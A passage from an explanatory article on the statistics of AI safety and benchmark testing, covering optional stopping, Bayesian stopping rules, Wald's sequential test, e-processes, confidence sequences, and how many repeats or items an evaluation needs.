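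Much of this disagreement is about which average to use. Suppose many testers examine a chatbot with a 5% harm rate. Each runs 100 prompts and stops if there are two failures or fewer; otherwise, the tester runs 100 more and combines the results. The testers who stop early report 1.6% on average, and those who continue report 5.2%. The harm rate across all the testers' prompts is exactly 5% on average, so Goodman and his co-authors are right about the whole collection. But a reader who has only one report, from a tester who stopped early, has a figure that is much too low.

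The critics are also right that comparing early stoppers with the rest overstates the bias a little, since the rest are slightly too high (5.2% instead of 5%). In medicine, 0.71 probably overstates the bias, and 0.85 may understate it because the early stoppers pull the average towards themselves. Either is a large error for someone choosing a treatment. AI safety tests often end with only a few failures, far below the 200 events at which the medical trials were least reliable.

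### Does the stopping rule matter to a Bayesian?

So far the test of a method has been how often it would mislead people who used it many times, which is the frequentist approach. Many Bayesian statisticians think this is the wrong test. They treat probability as a degree of belief and ask how much the data in hand should change it. In their view, a tester's reason for stopping is irrelevant if it depended only on the data collected so far. This is called the stopping rule principle. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that "the rules governing when data collection stops are irrelevant to data interpretation".

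Suppose a tester plans to run 100 prompts and sees two harmful outputs. A colleague plans to continue until the second harmful output, which happens to come on prompt 100. Both want to know whether they can reject a harm rate of 5%. Under the tester's plan, a system with that rate would produce two or fewer harmful outputs 11.8% of the time, so the tester can't reject it at the usual significance threshold. Under the colleague's plan, the same system would take at least 100 prompts to produce a second harmful output only 3.9% of the time, so the colleague can reject it. They reach different conclusions from the same data because they used different stopping rules.

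The likelihood ratio does not depend on the stopping plan. For a harm rate of 5% against 1%, it is 0.44 under both plans, because the plan multiplies the probability of the results under each rate by the same number, which cancels out.

*Optional stopping* (Rouder, 2014) used simulation to test whether Bayesian odds stay accurate when the results determine when to stop. Each simulated experiment had either no effect or an effect of a known size, with equal probability. Rouder added data until the odds reached ten to one for either hypothesis, or until there were 25 observations. If the odds are accurate, experiments that end at ten to one for an effect should come from the "effect" group ten times as often as from the other. They did, within the noise of the simulation. The odds also matched the true proportions when Rouder stopped on significance tests instead, even though one of those rules,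 stopping at the first result below the 5% threshold, gave a false positive rate of 11.5%.

Sanborn and Hills objected that a researcher can use optional stopping to get the result they want, and Rouder's own simulation shows how. If the true effect is zero but the researcher compares only a small positive effect with a small negative one, a researcher who stops at ten to one for the positive effect is twice as likely to reach those odds as to reach ten to one against. With unlimited data, they are certain to reach the odds they want. Rouder answers that both hypotheses are badly wrong in this case, so the odds between them are not useful whatever the stopping rule. That is fair, but a tester may not know that both are wrong.

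De Heide and Grünwald (2017) raise a more general objection in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*. Rouder drew each simulated effect from the prior, the distribution of beliefs held before seeing the data. This guarantees that the odds will be right on average, but only over effects that follow that distribution. In practice, most Bayesians use standard priors chosen partly for convenience. De Heide and Grünwald repeated the simulation with one fixed, plausible effect. With a fixed sample size the odds were slightly off, but when they stopped sampling once the odds reached ten to one, the odds at the early stops considerably overstated the evidence.

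One way to test whether people believe their priors is to offer them a bet. A common choice for pass-or-fail data is Jeffreys' prior, which makes rates near 0 or 1 much more likely than rates near one half. Someone who believed it should accept a bet that wins 11 cents if the true rate is within 0.01 of 0 or 1 and loses a dollar if it is between 0.49 and 0.51. Most of the Bayesians who were asked refused. The prior also changes with the stopping rule. For a tester who stops after a fixed number of failures, it no longer adds up to 1, so it is not a probability distribution.

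Mayo (2025), in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, objects to the principle itself. Mayo holds that evidence supports a claim only if the test would probably have exposed any flaws in the claim. A tester who can keep going until the desired result appears would have got that result whether or not the claim was true, and the likelihood ratio does not reflect this. Mayo argues that people who audit AI systems already reason this way when they criticise a developer for trying many measures of fairness and reporting the one that looks good. Mayo does accept some kinds of searching. Police who search a whole DNA database for a match are looking for the source of something real, and the search can make their conclusion more reliable.

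The two sides offer different guarantees, and one test can illustrate both. A regulator examines 1,000 systems, some with a harm rate of 5% and some with 1%. Each system is tested until it passes, which happens when the likelihood ratio favours 1% by ten to one. All the systems with a 1% rate eventually pass, but at most 10% of those with a 5% rate ever will, however long the testing continues. This 10% limit is a frequentist guarantee and requires no assumption about how common bad systems are.

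If 500 systems are good and 500 are bad, up to 50 bad systems pass along with the 500 good ones. A regulator who started with even odds and now puts the odds that a passing system is good at ten to one is right, which is the Bayesian guarantee. If 900 of the systems are bad, up to 90 of them pass along with only 100 good ones, and the true odds may be barely better than even. Wrong starting odds would also mislead a regulator who used a fixed number of prompts, but De Heide and Grünwald argue that stopping early makes the conclusion more sensitive to the rest of the prior as well.

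The frequentist guarantee holds here because the regulator compares two exact rates. De Heide and Grünwald explain that it holds for Bayesian tests whenever the hypothesis to reject is a single exact value. It usually fails when that hypothesis covers a range and the tester averages over it using a prior. "The harm rate is 1% or more" covers a range, so a safety tester cannot assume the guarantee holds. E-processes are one way to restore it.

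The stopping rule principle does not help the team that reran its 100-prompt test until the chatbot passed and then reported only the last run, because the principle applies to all the data, including the failed runs. Seeing those runs would keep a Bayesian from being misled by the pass.

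## Tests that stay valid when results are checked as they arrive

A tester can check the results after every trial and still keep the false positive rate at 5%, provided the test requires stronger evidence than it would if the results were checked only once. Statisticians have designed such tests since the 1940s. The early ones require the tester to fix the stopping rule in advance, while the newer ones, which recent work on AI evaluation uses, let the tester stop at any time and for any reason.

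### Wald's two boundaries

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the sequential probability ratio test, which manufacturers used during the Second World War to check the quality of their output. It chooses between two exact hypotheses. Suppose these are that a chatbot's harm rate is 2%, which is too high, and that it is 0.5%, which is acceptable. After every trial the tester computes the likelihood ratio for 0.5% against 2% from all the results so far. This is the other way up from Kaur's ratio, so large values now favour safety. Testing continues while the ratio lies between two boundaries:

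upper = (1 − β)/α and lower = β/(1 − α)

α is the acceptable chance of passing a system with a 2% failure rate, and β is the acceptable chance of failing one with a 0.5% failure rate. With both at 5%, the boundaries are 19 and 1/19. The ratio starts at 1. If the first 194 trials are all clean, it rises above 19 and the chatbot passes. If three of the first 82 trials are failures, it drops below 1/19 and the chatbot fails.

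A fixed test with the same two error rates takes 523 trials and passes the chatbot if it produces five or fewer harmful outputs. The sequential test takes an average of 324 trials if the true rate is 0.5% and 206 if it is 2%, according to Wald's approximate formulas. The real averages are somewhat higher, because a single harmful output can move the ratio well past the lower boundary.

Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that when one of the two hypotheses is true, no test with error rates as low as those of the sequential probability ratio test needs fewer trials on average. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) calculated how many trials it saves, compared with a test of fixed length, when evidence builds up in many small steps. The saving is 51% when both error rates are 5%, and 58% when both are 1%. If the two rates are equal, the saving is always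 at least 36%. It approaches 75% as the rates shrink, but reaches 70% only when they are about two in ten million. When the two rates are very small and very unequal, the saving can almost disappear.

If the true rate lies between the two hypotheses, the test can take longer on average than a fixed one, as the *Encyclopedia of Mathematics* entry *Sequential probability ratio test* notes. *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* suggests that medical researchers rarely adopted Wald's test because it might never end in this situation. It always ends if the trials are independent, but the number of trials it will need can't be known beforehand, which makes it hard to budget for.

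### A few planned looks

Medical researchers turned instead to group sequential designs, which allow a small number of looks at planned points. At each look they compute a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the treatment had no effect, and compare it with a threshold stricter than 5%. Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner (2023), in *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials*, compare three well-known sets of thresholds for five evenly spaced looks:

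| Look | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocock | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| Peto | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| O'Brien and Fleming | 0.000005 | 0.0013 | 0.0084 | 0.023 | 0.041 |

Pocock's rule requires the same number of standard errors at every look, here 2.41 instead of the usual 1.96. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* sets out the O'Brien-Fleming rule, which starts with a very high threshold and lowers it in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. This rule almost never stops a test at the first look, when estimates are least stable, and a tester who reaches the last look has lost very little by checking earlier. Pocock's rule stops sooner when an effect is large, but its threshold at the last look is higher.

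In a later method, alpha-spending, the tester decides beforehand how much of the 5% false positive rate can be used up by each stage. The looks can then fall a little earlier or later than planned. The same idea can help the tester who, after one failure, switched from the 299-trial plan for a claim of "below 1%" to the 473-trial one. That tester could instead plan both looks from the start, and pass the system after 368 trials with no failures or after 497 with one. Each look then adds about 2.5 percentage points to the false positive rate, for a total of 5% instead of 7.6%.

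Ciolino and colleagues describe a Brazilian stroke trial that used alpha-spending. The researchers planned to enrol 690 patients and to analyse the results after a quarter, a half and three-quarters of them had completed follow-up. At the first analysis, with 174 patients, the p-value was 0.004, below the limit of 0.0125, so they stopped the trial. The odds ratio in favour of removing the clot mechanically was 2.24, and it was 2.28 once they included all 221 patients enrolled by then. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because 174 of the 221 patients were in both analyses.

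A design can also include a rule for stopping for futility, when the trial is unlikely to show an effect. Another stroke trial, of intensive glucose control, stopped for futility after enrolling 1,151 of a planned 1,400 patients. Stopping for futility can't raise the false positive rate, because it never produces a positive result, but it can cause researchers to miss a real effect.

Planned looks work well when a committee meets every few months, but less well when results arrive continuously. Lindon, of Netflix, describes software updates that go first to a small random group of devices, which each send back a stream of measurements. A faulty update keeps harming users until the next planned look. Lindon argues that tests allowing a look at any moment are clearly better here.

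### Evidence as a fair bet

In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) explain these tests through gambling. The tester starts with one unit of play money and bets against the hypothesis. Before each trial, the tester chooses a payout for each possible result. The payouts can be anything, as long as they average no more than the stake if the hypothesis is true. The tester then stakes all the money, sees the result, and carries the payout into the next trial.

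The running total is an e-process, which measures evidence against a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the expected value of the total is at most 1 at any stopping time. A large total means that either the tester has been very lucky or the hypothesis is false. The tester may change the bet between trials based on earlier results, as long as each bet is placed before the result it applies to.

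If the hypothesis is true, the tester has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however many times the tester looks. To see why, suppose the tester stops betting on reaching 20. The tester then holds at most 1 on average. If the chance of reaching 20 were more than 5%, those wins alone would bring the average above 0.05 × 20 = 1. In general, the chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α. This is Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939.

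A test is anytime-valid if it keeps its stated error rate no matter when the tester looks at the results or stops. One such test rejects the hypothesis when an e-process reaches 1/α. The tester doesn't have to name a stopping rule, and can stop because the money has run out or the launch date has moved. When both hypotheses are exact, the likelihood ratio is itself an e-process, and it grows faster on average than any other if the alternative is true. Rejecting when this ratio reaches 1/α is Wald's test with β set to zero, which removes the lower boundary and makes the upper one 1/α, or 20 when α is 0.05. A low value shows only that the tester has not yet collected enough evidence against the hypothesis, which may still be false.

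### A safety test from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to reject the hypothesis that a chatbot's harm rate is at least 2%, and bets that the rate is 0.5%. The developer keeps a running total that starts at 1. A clean trial has probability 0.995 if the rate is 0.5% and 0.98 if it is 2%, so each clean trial multiplies the total by 0.995/0.98, or about 1.0153. Each failure multiplies it by 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. The developer rejects the hypothesis when the total reaches 20.

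The hypothesis covers every rate from 2% upwards, so the bet has to be fair, or worse than fair for the tester, at all of them. If the true rate is p, the average multiplier for one trial is

(1 − p) × 0.995/0.98 + p × 0.25 = 1.0153 − 0.7653p

This equals 1 at p = 0.02 and falls as p rises (at p = 0.05 it is 0.977). The total therefore has an expected value of at most 1 at any stopping time, and Ville's inequality limits the false positive rate to 5% for every harm rate of 2% or more. The proof also holds if the harm rate drifts during the test, as long as the chance of failure on each trial, given everything before it, is never below 2%.

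With no failures, the total reaches 20 after ln(20)/ln(1.0153), which rounds up to 198 trials. Each failure costs about 91 more clean trials, because it takes that many to multiply the total by four again. The last row shows how many trials a fixed test needs if the tester decides beforehand to allow that number of failures:

| Failures | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trials needed with the bet | 198 | 290 | 382 | 475 |
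| Trials needed in a fixed test | 149 | 236 | 313 | 386 |

The extra 49 trials in the first column are needed so that the test can continue after a failure. If the tester had bet on a rate of zero, the total would have reached 20 after 149 clean trials, just as in the fixed test, but a single failure would have multiplied it by zero and permanently ended the test. Ramdas and colleagues call this "betting the farm" and advise against it.

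A chatbot with a true rate of 0.5% has a 47% chance of passing the fixed 149-trial test. With the bet, it is certain to pass eventually, after about 367 trials on average. It has a 37% chance of passing on trial 198, the earliest point at which it can pass.

If the tester bets on 0.1% instead of 0.5%, 157 clean trials are enough, but each failure adds about 156 more. Betting on 0.5% favours systems with a failure rate close to that. If the true rate is above about 1.1%, the total tends to shrink, so a chatbot with a rate of 1.5% has only about a 22% chance of ever passing, even though it meets the limit.

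A tester who is unsure which failure rate to bet on can split the money between several. With half on 0.5% and half on 0.1%, the combined total reaches 20 after 171 clean trials. This total is still an e-process as long as the tester chooses the split in advance.

### Intervals that hold at every moment

The same method can also estimate the rate. The tester bets against every possible rate at once, and at any moment keeps the rates for which the total is still below 20. This produces a confidence sequence, a series of ranges updated as results arrive. The probability that every range in the series contains the true rate is at least 95%. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only at one sample size fixed in advance.

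One simple version spreads the starting money evenly over all rates between 0 and 1. After k successes in n trials, it keeps every rate at which the probability of exactly k successes is more than 1/(20(n + 1)). For the model that answered 350 of 500 benchmark items correctly, the kept rates run from 62.6% to 76.7%. The ordinary interval ran from 66% to 74%, so allowing for checks at any time makes the range about three-quarters wider.

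Spreading the money evenly across possible harm rates is a poor choice for a safety test, because most of it is then bet on high rates that nobody thought likely. After 299 clean trials, this approach rules out only harm rates above 2.9%, whereas a test with the number of trials fixed in advance would rule out those above 1%.

A tester who has set a limit can stop as soon as the whole range lies above or below it. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this rule to decide whether a model breaks a requirement too often on a given prompt. Unlike the one-sided bet above, this rule can show either that the model exceeds the limit or that it stays within it. In both cases the tester should report the range as well as the raw average, since the average at the moment of stopping can still be biased.

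### Uses in model evaluation

Most recent applications aim to reduce the cost of marking. *CELEUS* (2026) starts with a large pool of benchmark items whose correct answers are hidden. A small model predicts how the model under test will do on each item. At each step, the method picks an item at random, favouring those where the prediction seems least reliable, then reveals the correct answer and updates the overall estimate. It gives extra weight to items that were unlikely to be picked, so that the estimate doesn't lean towards the difficult ones. An e-process turns the results into a confidence sequence, and testing stops when the current interval is five percentage points wide.

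The paper reports the median number of labels that each method needed on three benchmarks:

| | SST-2 (film reviews) | MMLU (exam questions) | AG News (news topics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard e-process, items chosen at random | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| CELEUS without predictions | 3,844 | 5,110 | 8,298 |
| Full CELEUS | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |

The full method saves 54% to 62% of the labels needed by a standard e-process, which is also anytime-valid. More than half of that saving remains when the method chooses items evenly and makes no predictions. A fixed random sample of 1,537 items gives an ordinary 95% interval no more than five percentage points wide whatever the model's accuracy, so being able to check results at any time still takes at least twice as many labels here. The model under test has to answer every item in the pool first, so the method saves only labels and is most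 useful when people do the marking.

*CELEUS* presents stronger evidence on error control. An earlier method, Cer-Eval, divides the items into groups, revises the groups as results come in, and computes its interval from the same results. In a simulation designed to test the effect of this reuse, Cer-Eval's 95% interval at the stopping point missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for CELEUS.

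Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, predict a new model's results from those of earlier models on the same questions. Wrong predictions make their confidence sequences narrow more slowly but don't make them invalid. Their experiments, all on synthetic data, compared several ways of choosing the next question. None was always best, and choosing at random was often competitive. One reason is that if a rule almost never picks certain questions, the results on those questions need large corrections, which force the tester to place smaller bets. An evaluator who wants this guarantee of validity could reasonably start with random sampling and add predictions only if they turn out to help.

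Leaderboards raise a different problem, because every pair of models is another chance to make a false claim. In *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten open models repeatedly on four benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ranking from a single run differed from the ranking over 20 runs in nine cases out of 20. Their method keeps a separate e-process for each direction of each pair and raises the threshold to allow for the number of comparisons, so that the chance of ever certifying any false ordering is at most 5%.

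On GSM8K, the method certified the order of 41 of the 45 model pairs after two complete runs. The fastest rival with the same guarantee needed six, so the method used 67% fewer. Three closely matched models remained unranked against one another after all 20 runs, whereas a numbered list would have implied an order that the results did not support. The certified rankings apply only to the questions in the benchmark, and a different set of mathematics problems might produce another order.

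E-processes can also determine how many times to ask a model the same question. *CITE* (Ota, Iwase and colleagues, 2026) and *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) both stop sampling once they can certify which answer the model gives most often. Ota and colleagues stress that this does not certify that the answer is correct. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies the same mathematics to audits in which testers change their attacks as they go.

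### What these methods cannot repair

**A biased judge.** The bet is on how often the judge marks outputs as harmful, which can differ from the true harm rate. Suppose a chatbot's true harm rate is 2.5%, above the limit, but the judge misses four in five harmful outputs. The marked rate is then 0.5%, and the chatbot is certain to pass eventually. More trials make the estimate of the marked rate more precise but don't remove the bias, so the tester has to measure the bias and correct for it separately.

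A total of 20 is evidence against the hypothesis that the failure rate was at least 2% throughout testing, but if the system changed during testing, it doesn't show that the latest version's rate is below 2%. Suppose a developer changes the system prompt after 190 clean trials, and the new version has a failure rate of 10%. The new version needs only eight more clean trials to pass, and it has a 43% chance of producing them. The total therefore has to go back to 1 after any change.

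**Dependent trials.** Suppose prompts come in families of ten, and a model either fails a whole family or handles all of it safely. It fails 2% of families, and the tester finishes each family before starting the next. After one clean answer, the next nine are certain to be clean, but the bet pays out as if each could have failed. The model passes if the first 20 families are clean, which happens 67% of the time. Older sequential methods have the same weakness. For example, BSI's *sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes*, an industrial standard, assumes that defects occur independently.

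The remedy is to place one bet on each family. Gao and colleagues similarly group results that may depend on one another, such as the turns of a conversation. They warn that nobody can tell from the finished scores whether results are independent. For example, two runs with different random seeds may still share a cache. Their fallback is to treat each complete run as a single observation, which is safe but slow. On ACEBench, a test of tool use, their usual method identified the top four models after four runs, while the fallback had not done so after 20.

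**A hypothesis chosen after seeing the data.** A tester may switch the bet from 0.5% to 0.8% after 300 trials, but only for later trials. If the tester keeps recalculating the whole total using whichever rate best fits the results, the total is no longer an e-process. It is then certain to reach 20 eventually, even if the true rate is exactly 2%.

Changing the limit causes a similar problem. If the total stalls at 12 and the tester then switches to testing "at least 3%", the second test adds its own 5% error rate to that of the first. A tester who may want to change the limit should use a confidence sequence from the start, because it covers every possible limit at once.

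## Deciding when a benchmark has been run enough times

A tester can make a benchmark score more precise by adding new items or giving the model more attempts at the old ones. A new item usually helps more, because it reduces both the noise from the choice of items and the noise in the model's answers, while another attempt at an old item reduces only the second.

### More items or more repeats

For a benchmark with n items and R attempts at each, the standard error of the average score is

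standard error = √(B/n + W/(nR))

B, the between-item variance, measures how much the model's true success rate differs from item to item. W, the within-item variance, measures how much the results of repeated attempts at the same item differ, averaged over all items.

If a benchmark has 200 items, with a between-item variance (B) of 0.15 and a within-item variance (W) of 0.06, one attempt at each item gives a standard error of √(0.21/200), or 3.2 percentage points. Ten attempts at each give √(0.156/200), or 2.8 points, and even unlimited attempts would leave it at 2.7. The 1,800 extra answers reduce the standard error by less than half a point, and adding about 70 new items with one attempt at each would reduce it as much. With one attempt at each of 2,000 different items, the standard error would be 1.0 point.

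Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances for 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five attempts at each problem under each of two prompts. Repeats can reduce the variance of a score by a factor of at most 1 + W/B. The median factor was 1.34, so unlimited repeats would narrow the confidence interval by 14% for a typical model, and by 23% for the model that gained most. The gains were small because the models got the same result on all five attempts at about 80% of the problems. The researchers used a low temperature, which makes answers less varied, so repeats may help more at higher temperatures.

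New items can be expensive to write and check. Zhou and colleagues give the number of repeats that makes the best use of a budget:

R = √((W/B) × (cost of a new item / cost of one answer))

If a new item costs 100 times as much as an answer, the right number of attempts per item in the 200-item example is √(0.4 × 100), or about six. Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three attempts per item even when repeats add little precision, because a tester cannot separate B from W with only one attempt per item.

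B drops out of the formula if the tester wants to know only how the model does on the benchmark's own questions. In that case, ten attempts cut the standard error in the example from 1.7 points to 0.5. In the programming study, treating all 495 attempts as independent would have given an interval about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the same 99.

In an experiment on the MMLU exam questions, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance to the questions. Asking every question three times produced errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from a plan that used all the new questions first and then varied the wording of the prompt. Varying the wording continued to reduce the error after the new questions had run out.

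Benchmark items can also be less independent than they look. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) examines benchmarks that draw their items from only two to ten sources, such as a few exams. Adding more items from the same exams does not reduce the uncertainty due to differences between exams. Repeated ratings from a judge have a similar weakness. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) estimates that, on one benchmark, ten ratings of the same item provide only as much information as one to two independent ratings.

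### Repeats are worth more when comparing models

When two models answer the same items, much of the between-item noise cancels in the difference between their scores, since a hard question is usually hard for both, but the noise in each model's answers remains. Suppose the variance between attempts at the same item, W, is 0.06 for each model on 200 shared items, and the gap between their true success rates has a variance of 0.03 across items. With R attempts per item, the standard error of the difference in scores is √(0.03/200 + 0.12/(200R)). Increasing R from 1 to 10 cuts it from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4.

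Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models across benchmarks and found that the noise from models answering the same question differently on each attempt was usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, if two models each solve about half and the analyst compares only their totals, the gap must reach about 11 percentage points to be statistically significant. Comparing the models problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over repeated attempts lowers it to between 2 and 4.

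However, repeated runs can't make up for a benchmark with too few problems. Zhou and colleagues compared their models problem by problem, with five attempts each, and still could not tell which model was better in 12 of the 15 pairs of adjacent models in their ranking.

Attempts made on a single day also miss later changes in the model. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) ran the same set of about 100 everyday tests on commercial models every day for two weeks in August 2026, and the top three models frequently swapped places. Some of this may be noise, because one run of 100 tests is a small sample, but a tester who wants to describe a service over a month should spread the repeats over that month.

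### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

The tester can also let the results determine the number of attempts, as the UK AI Security Institute's optstop does. Its width rule stops repeating an item once the credible interval for that item's success rate is narrow enough. The rule also applies to a whole grouping, usually one model on one task, and skips any remaining attempts once the grouping's interval is narrow enough. The tester sets one target width for items and another for groupings. The default is a 97% interval, and the validation used a target width of 0.05.

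A tighter target takes more attempts to meet. In one trial on three benchmarks with 1,500 planned attempts, Pilditch found that optstop needed 117 attempts to meet a target of 0.2 and 608 to meet a target of 0.05. The items have to come in random order, because otherwise the early ones may be easier than the rest. Inspect, the institute's evaluation software, can shuffle them but doesn't by default.

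The fallback rule, "stabilisation", fits a straight line to the last 15 interval widths and stops when the line is almost flat. This is a weaker reason to stop, because intervals always narrow more slowly as data accumulate. Pilditch tested the rule on artificial data with the flatness threshold loosened a hundredfold. It stopped after 19% to 25% of the planned attempts, whether the target width was 0.05 or 0.005. With the default threshold, it would not have ended any of the runs in the main validation, so nobody yet knows how it behaves in normal use.

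An experiment in *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory behind AI evaluations, used a similar rule, stopping when the standard error changed by less than 0.0001 between steps. If each step adds one item and the total variance is 0.21, as in the 200-item example, this happens after about 174 items. The standard error is then still 3.5 points, so the 95% interval extends almost 7 points either way.

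### How well optstop's early stops matched the full runs

Pilditch tested optstop in nine settings, combining three kinds of score (pass or fail, ratings on a scale, and continuous scores) with low, medium and high performance. Each setting had about 200 items, with ten attempts per item. The tests ran in "shadow mode", which completes every planned attempt and records where optstop would have stopped, so Pilditch could compare the score at that point with the score from all attempts.

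Stopping early would have cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97%. On a scale from 0 to 1, the scores at the stopping point differed from the full-run scores by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. With pass-or-fail marking, optstop would have stopped after 318 of 2,000 attempts for a model that scored about 5%, and after 815 of 1,980 for one that scored about 50%.

These savings depend on the original plan. Ten attempts per item is generous, and a plan with fewer attempts has less to cut. Pilditch also checked fixed samples of the same sizes as the early stops, and for pass-or-fail scores the averages of these samples were within 0.017 of the full result. A tester who had guessed the right number of attempts would therefore have done about as well without optstop, whose advantage is that the tester doesn't have to guess.

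Pilditch relies on the Bayesian argument that the stopping rule doesn't matter, and says that the width target doesn't guarantee how often the interval will contain the true rate. In a simulation with a fixed number of attempts, the model behind optstop produced 94% intervals that contained the true rate only about 80% of the time. The variance formula can account for this. The model's intervals describe the average over the items tested, so they leave out B, but the simulation compared them with the rate for all possible items. The simulation used ten attempts per item and a B equal to W/10, which makes the correct standard error √2 times as large as the one used for the intervals. That alone would lower the coverage from 94% to about 82%.

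In the 200-item example, about 450 attempts would be enough for a five-point interval around the model's average on those 200 items. But a 97% interval for new items of the same kind would be at least 12 points wide, however many repeats the tester ran. Anyone who reports an optstop interval should therefore say that it applies only to the items in the benchmark.

### The safeguard for rare successes

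As a safeguard for rare successes, optstop widens the interval fivefold when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The main validation never tested this safeguard because even the weakest model scored about 5%.

Pilditch tested the safeguard separately in an appendix, on artificial data for 200 items with ten attempts at each. The simulated model's success rate was set to 1%, but in the data it succeeded on 0.65% of attempts. Without the safeguard, optstop stopped after 120 attempts and estimated the rate at 2.7%, about four times the rate in the data. With the safeguard, it continued to 910 attempts and estimated 0.8%.

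This is encouraging, but the test switched the safeguard on at any estimated rate below 10%, whereas the released version switches it on only below 1%. The estimate at attempt 120 was 2.7%, so if the released version uses the same estimate, the safeguard would have been off and the run would have ended there. A tester who expects rare successes should raise the limit.

The statistical model also can't represent a success rate below 0.25% on any item, so it will overstate the average if the AI system succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on every item.

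### Planned looks with a rule for each purpose

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) uses a group sequential design with Pocock's thresholds. At each look, the tester can stop when one model is clearly better, when the gap is too small to matter, when a score is clearly above or below a threshold, or when a useful difference has become unlikely. The tester can also stop when the interval is narrow enough to reveal the smallest difference they care about, or when more data would add too little precision.

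The researchers replayed results for 206 models that interpret images and text, on a benchmark of about 14,400 questions. Stopping at an interval of 2.5 points either way skipped 80% of the questions. The diminishing-returns rule skipped 44% and lost only 0.132 points of precision. The later questions added so little because the overall score is an equally weighted average of the scores on several datasets. If a small, noisy dataset runs out of questions, the overall score stays uncertain, and thousands more questions from the larger datasets barely help. Diminishing returns can therefore be a sign that the benchmark needs more questions like those in the small dataset.

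When comparing two models more than 2 points apart, the method usually saved at least 60% of the questions, but pairs less than 1.2 points apart typically needed the whole benchmark. If the tester treated models within 2 points of each other as equal, many of these close comparisons could end early too.

Arviv and colleagues also report that their method separated 76% of 1,000 pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 questions. Much of this advantage probably comes from the higher limit on questions, since their method could use all 14,400 when a pair was close. They did not correct for the number of pairs, so a tester who wants a full ranking would need stricter thresholds.

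Their framework is better than optstop for deciding which of two models to use, because it controls the risk of a false claim. However, it treats each question as one observation and doesn't help the tester choose between adding new questions and repeating old ones. Both systems are meant for testers who want to know an average.

### How a precise average can hide a rare ability

Suppose a model can carry out a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts. This adds only 0.1 percentage points to its average score, so a tester whose interval is five points wide can't distinguish it from a model that never succeeds. Stopping early also makes the tester less likely to see the ability at all. The chance of seeing at least one success is 86% in 2,000 attempts, 60% in 910 and 11% in 120. Raising it to 95% takes 2,995 attempts, the same number needed to claim that the success rate is below one in 1,000.

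The successes may also come from a single item. If a model succeeds 20% of the time on one item out of 200 and never on the others, its average is again one in 1,000. Ten attempts at every item would reveal the ability 89% of the time, but three would reveal it only 49% of the time. The *Early Stopping* page in Inspect's documentation suggests skipping further attempts at an item after consistent results, including consistent failures. That is sensible for estimating an average but would often miss this ability.

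Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, found the same pattern in unsafe answers. They gave 5,694 prompts to Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model, and 7.50% of the answers were unsafe with five answers per prompt, compared with 7.54% with 150. Anyone relying on that average would have stopped at five, when 771 prompts had produced at least one unsafe answer. With 150 answers per prompt, that number doubled to 1,554, because 16% of the prompts whose first five answers were safe later produced an unsafe one.

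Some of those later failures may be marking errors. A human reviewer who checked 200 answers disagreed with about one in five of the judge's "unsafe" marks, and a single wrong "unsafe" mark among a prompt's 150 answers is enough to count the prompt as failing.

To search more efficiently, the researchers also trained a program on the first five answers to each prompt to predict which of the clean prompts would fail later. The 10% it ranked riskiest contained 25% of the hidden failures. Simply choosing the prompts most similar to known failures worked almost as well.

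Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, apply this idea to estimating very low error rates. With ordinary sampling, measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of one in a million takes about ten million attempts. They generated many versions of school mathematics problems by changing the names and numbers, and found that a few values caused most of the errors. For one model and problem, 82% of the errors involved the fraction 2/7. By sampling such values more often and correcting for this in the estimate, they reduced the number of attempts needed by a factor of up to 156. The method uses observed failures to identify these values, so evaluators must find some failures before they can use it.

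If the first few thousand attempts produce no failures, the tester may have to make failures more common artificially. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) does this for models trained to write more secure code. In its main example, 2,000 runs of each model typically contain no failures, and measuring the two failure rates directly would take a few hundred thousand runs. The method reverses and exaggerates the effect of the training until failures are frequent, measures how often they occur, and uses the result to estimate the original model's failure rate.

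More attempts may not help if each one is too short. An agent that needs two hours to finish a task will fail all 3,000 attempts if each is cut off after an hour. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that limiting how much compute an agent can use on a task can make it look less capable than it is, especially with newer models.

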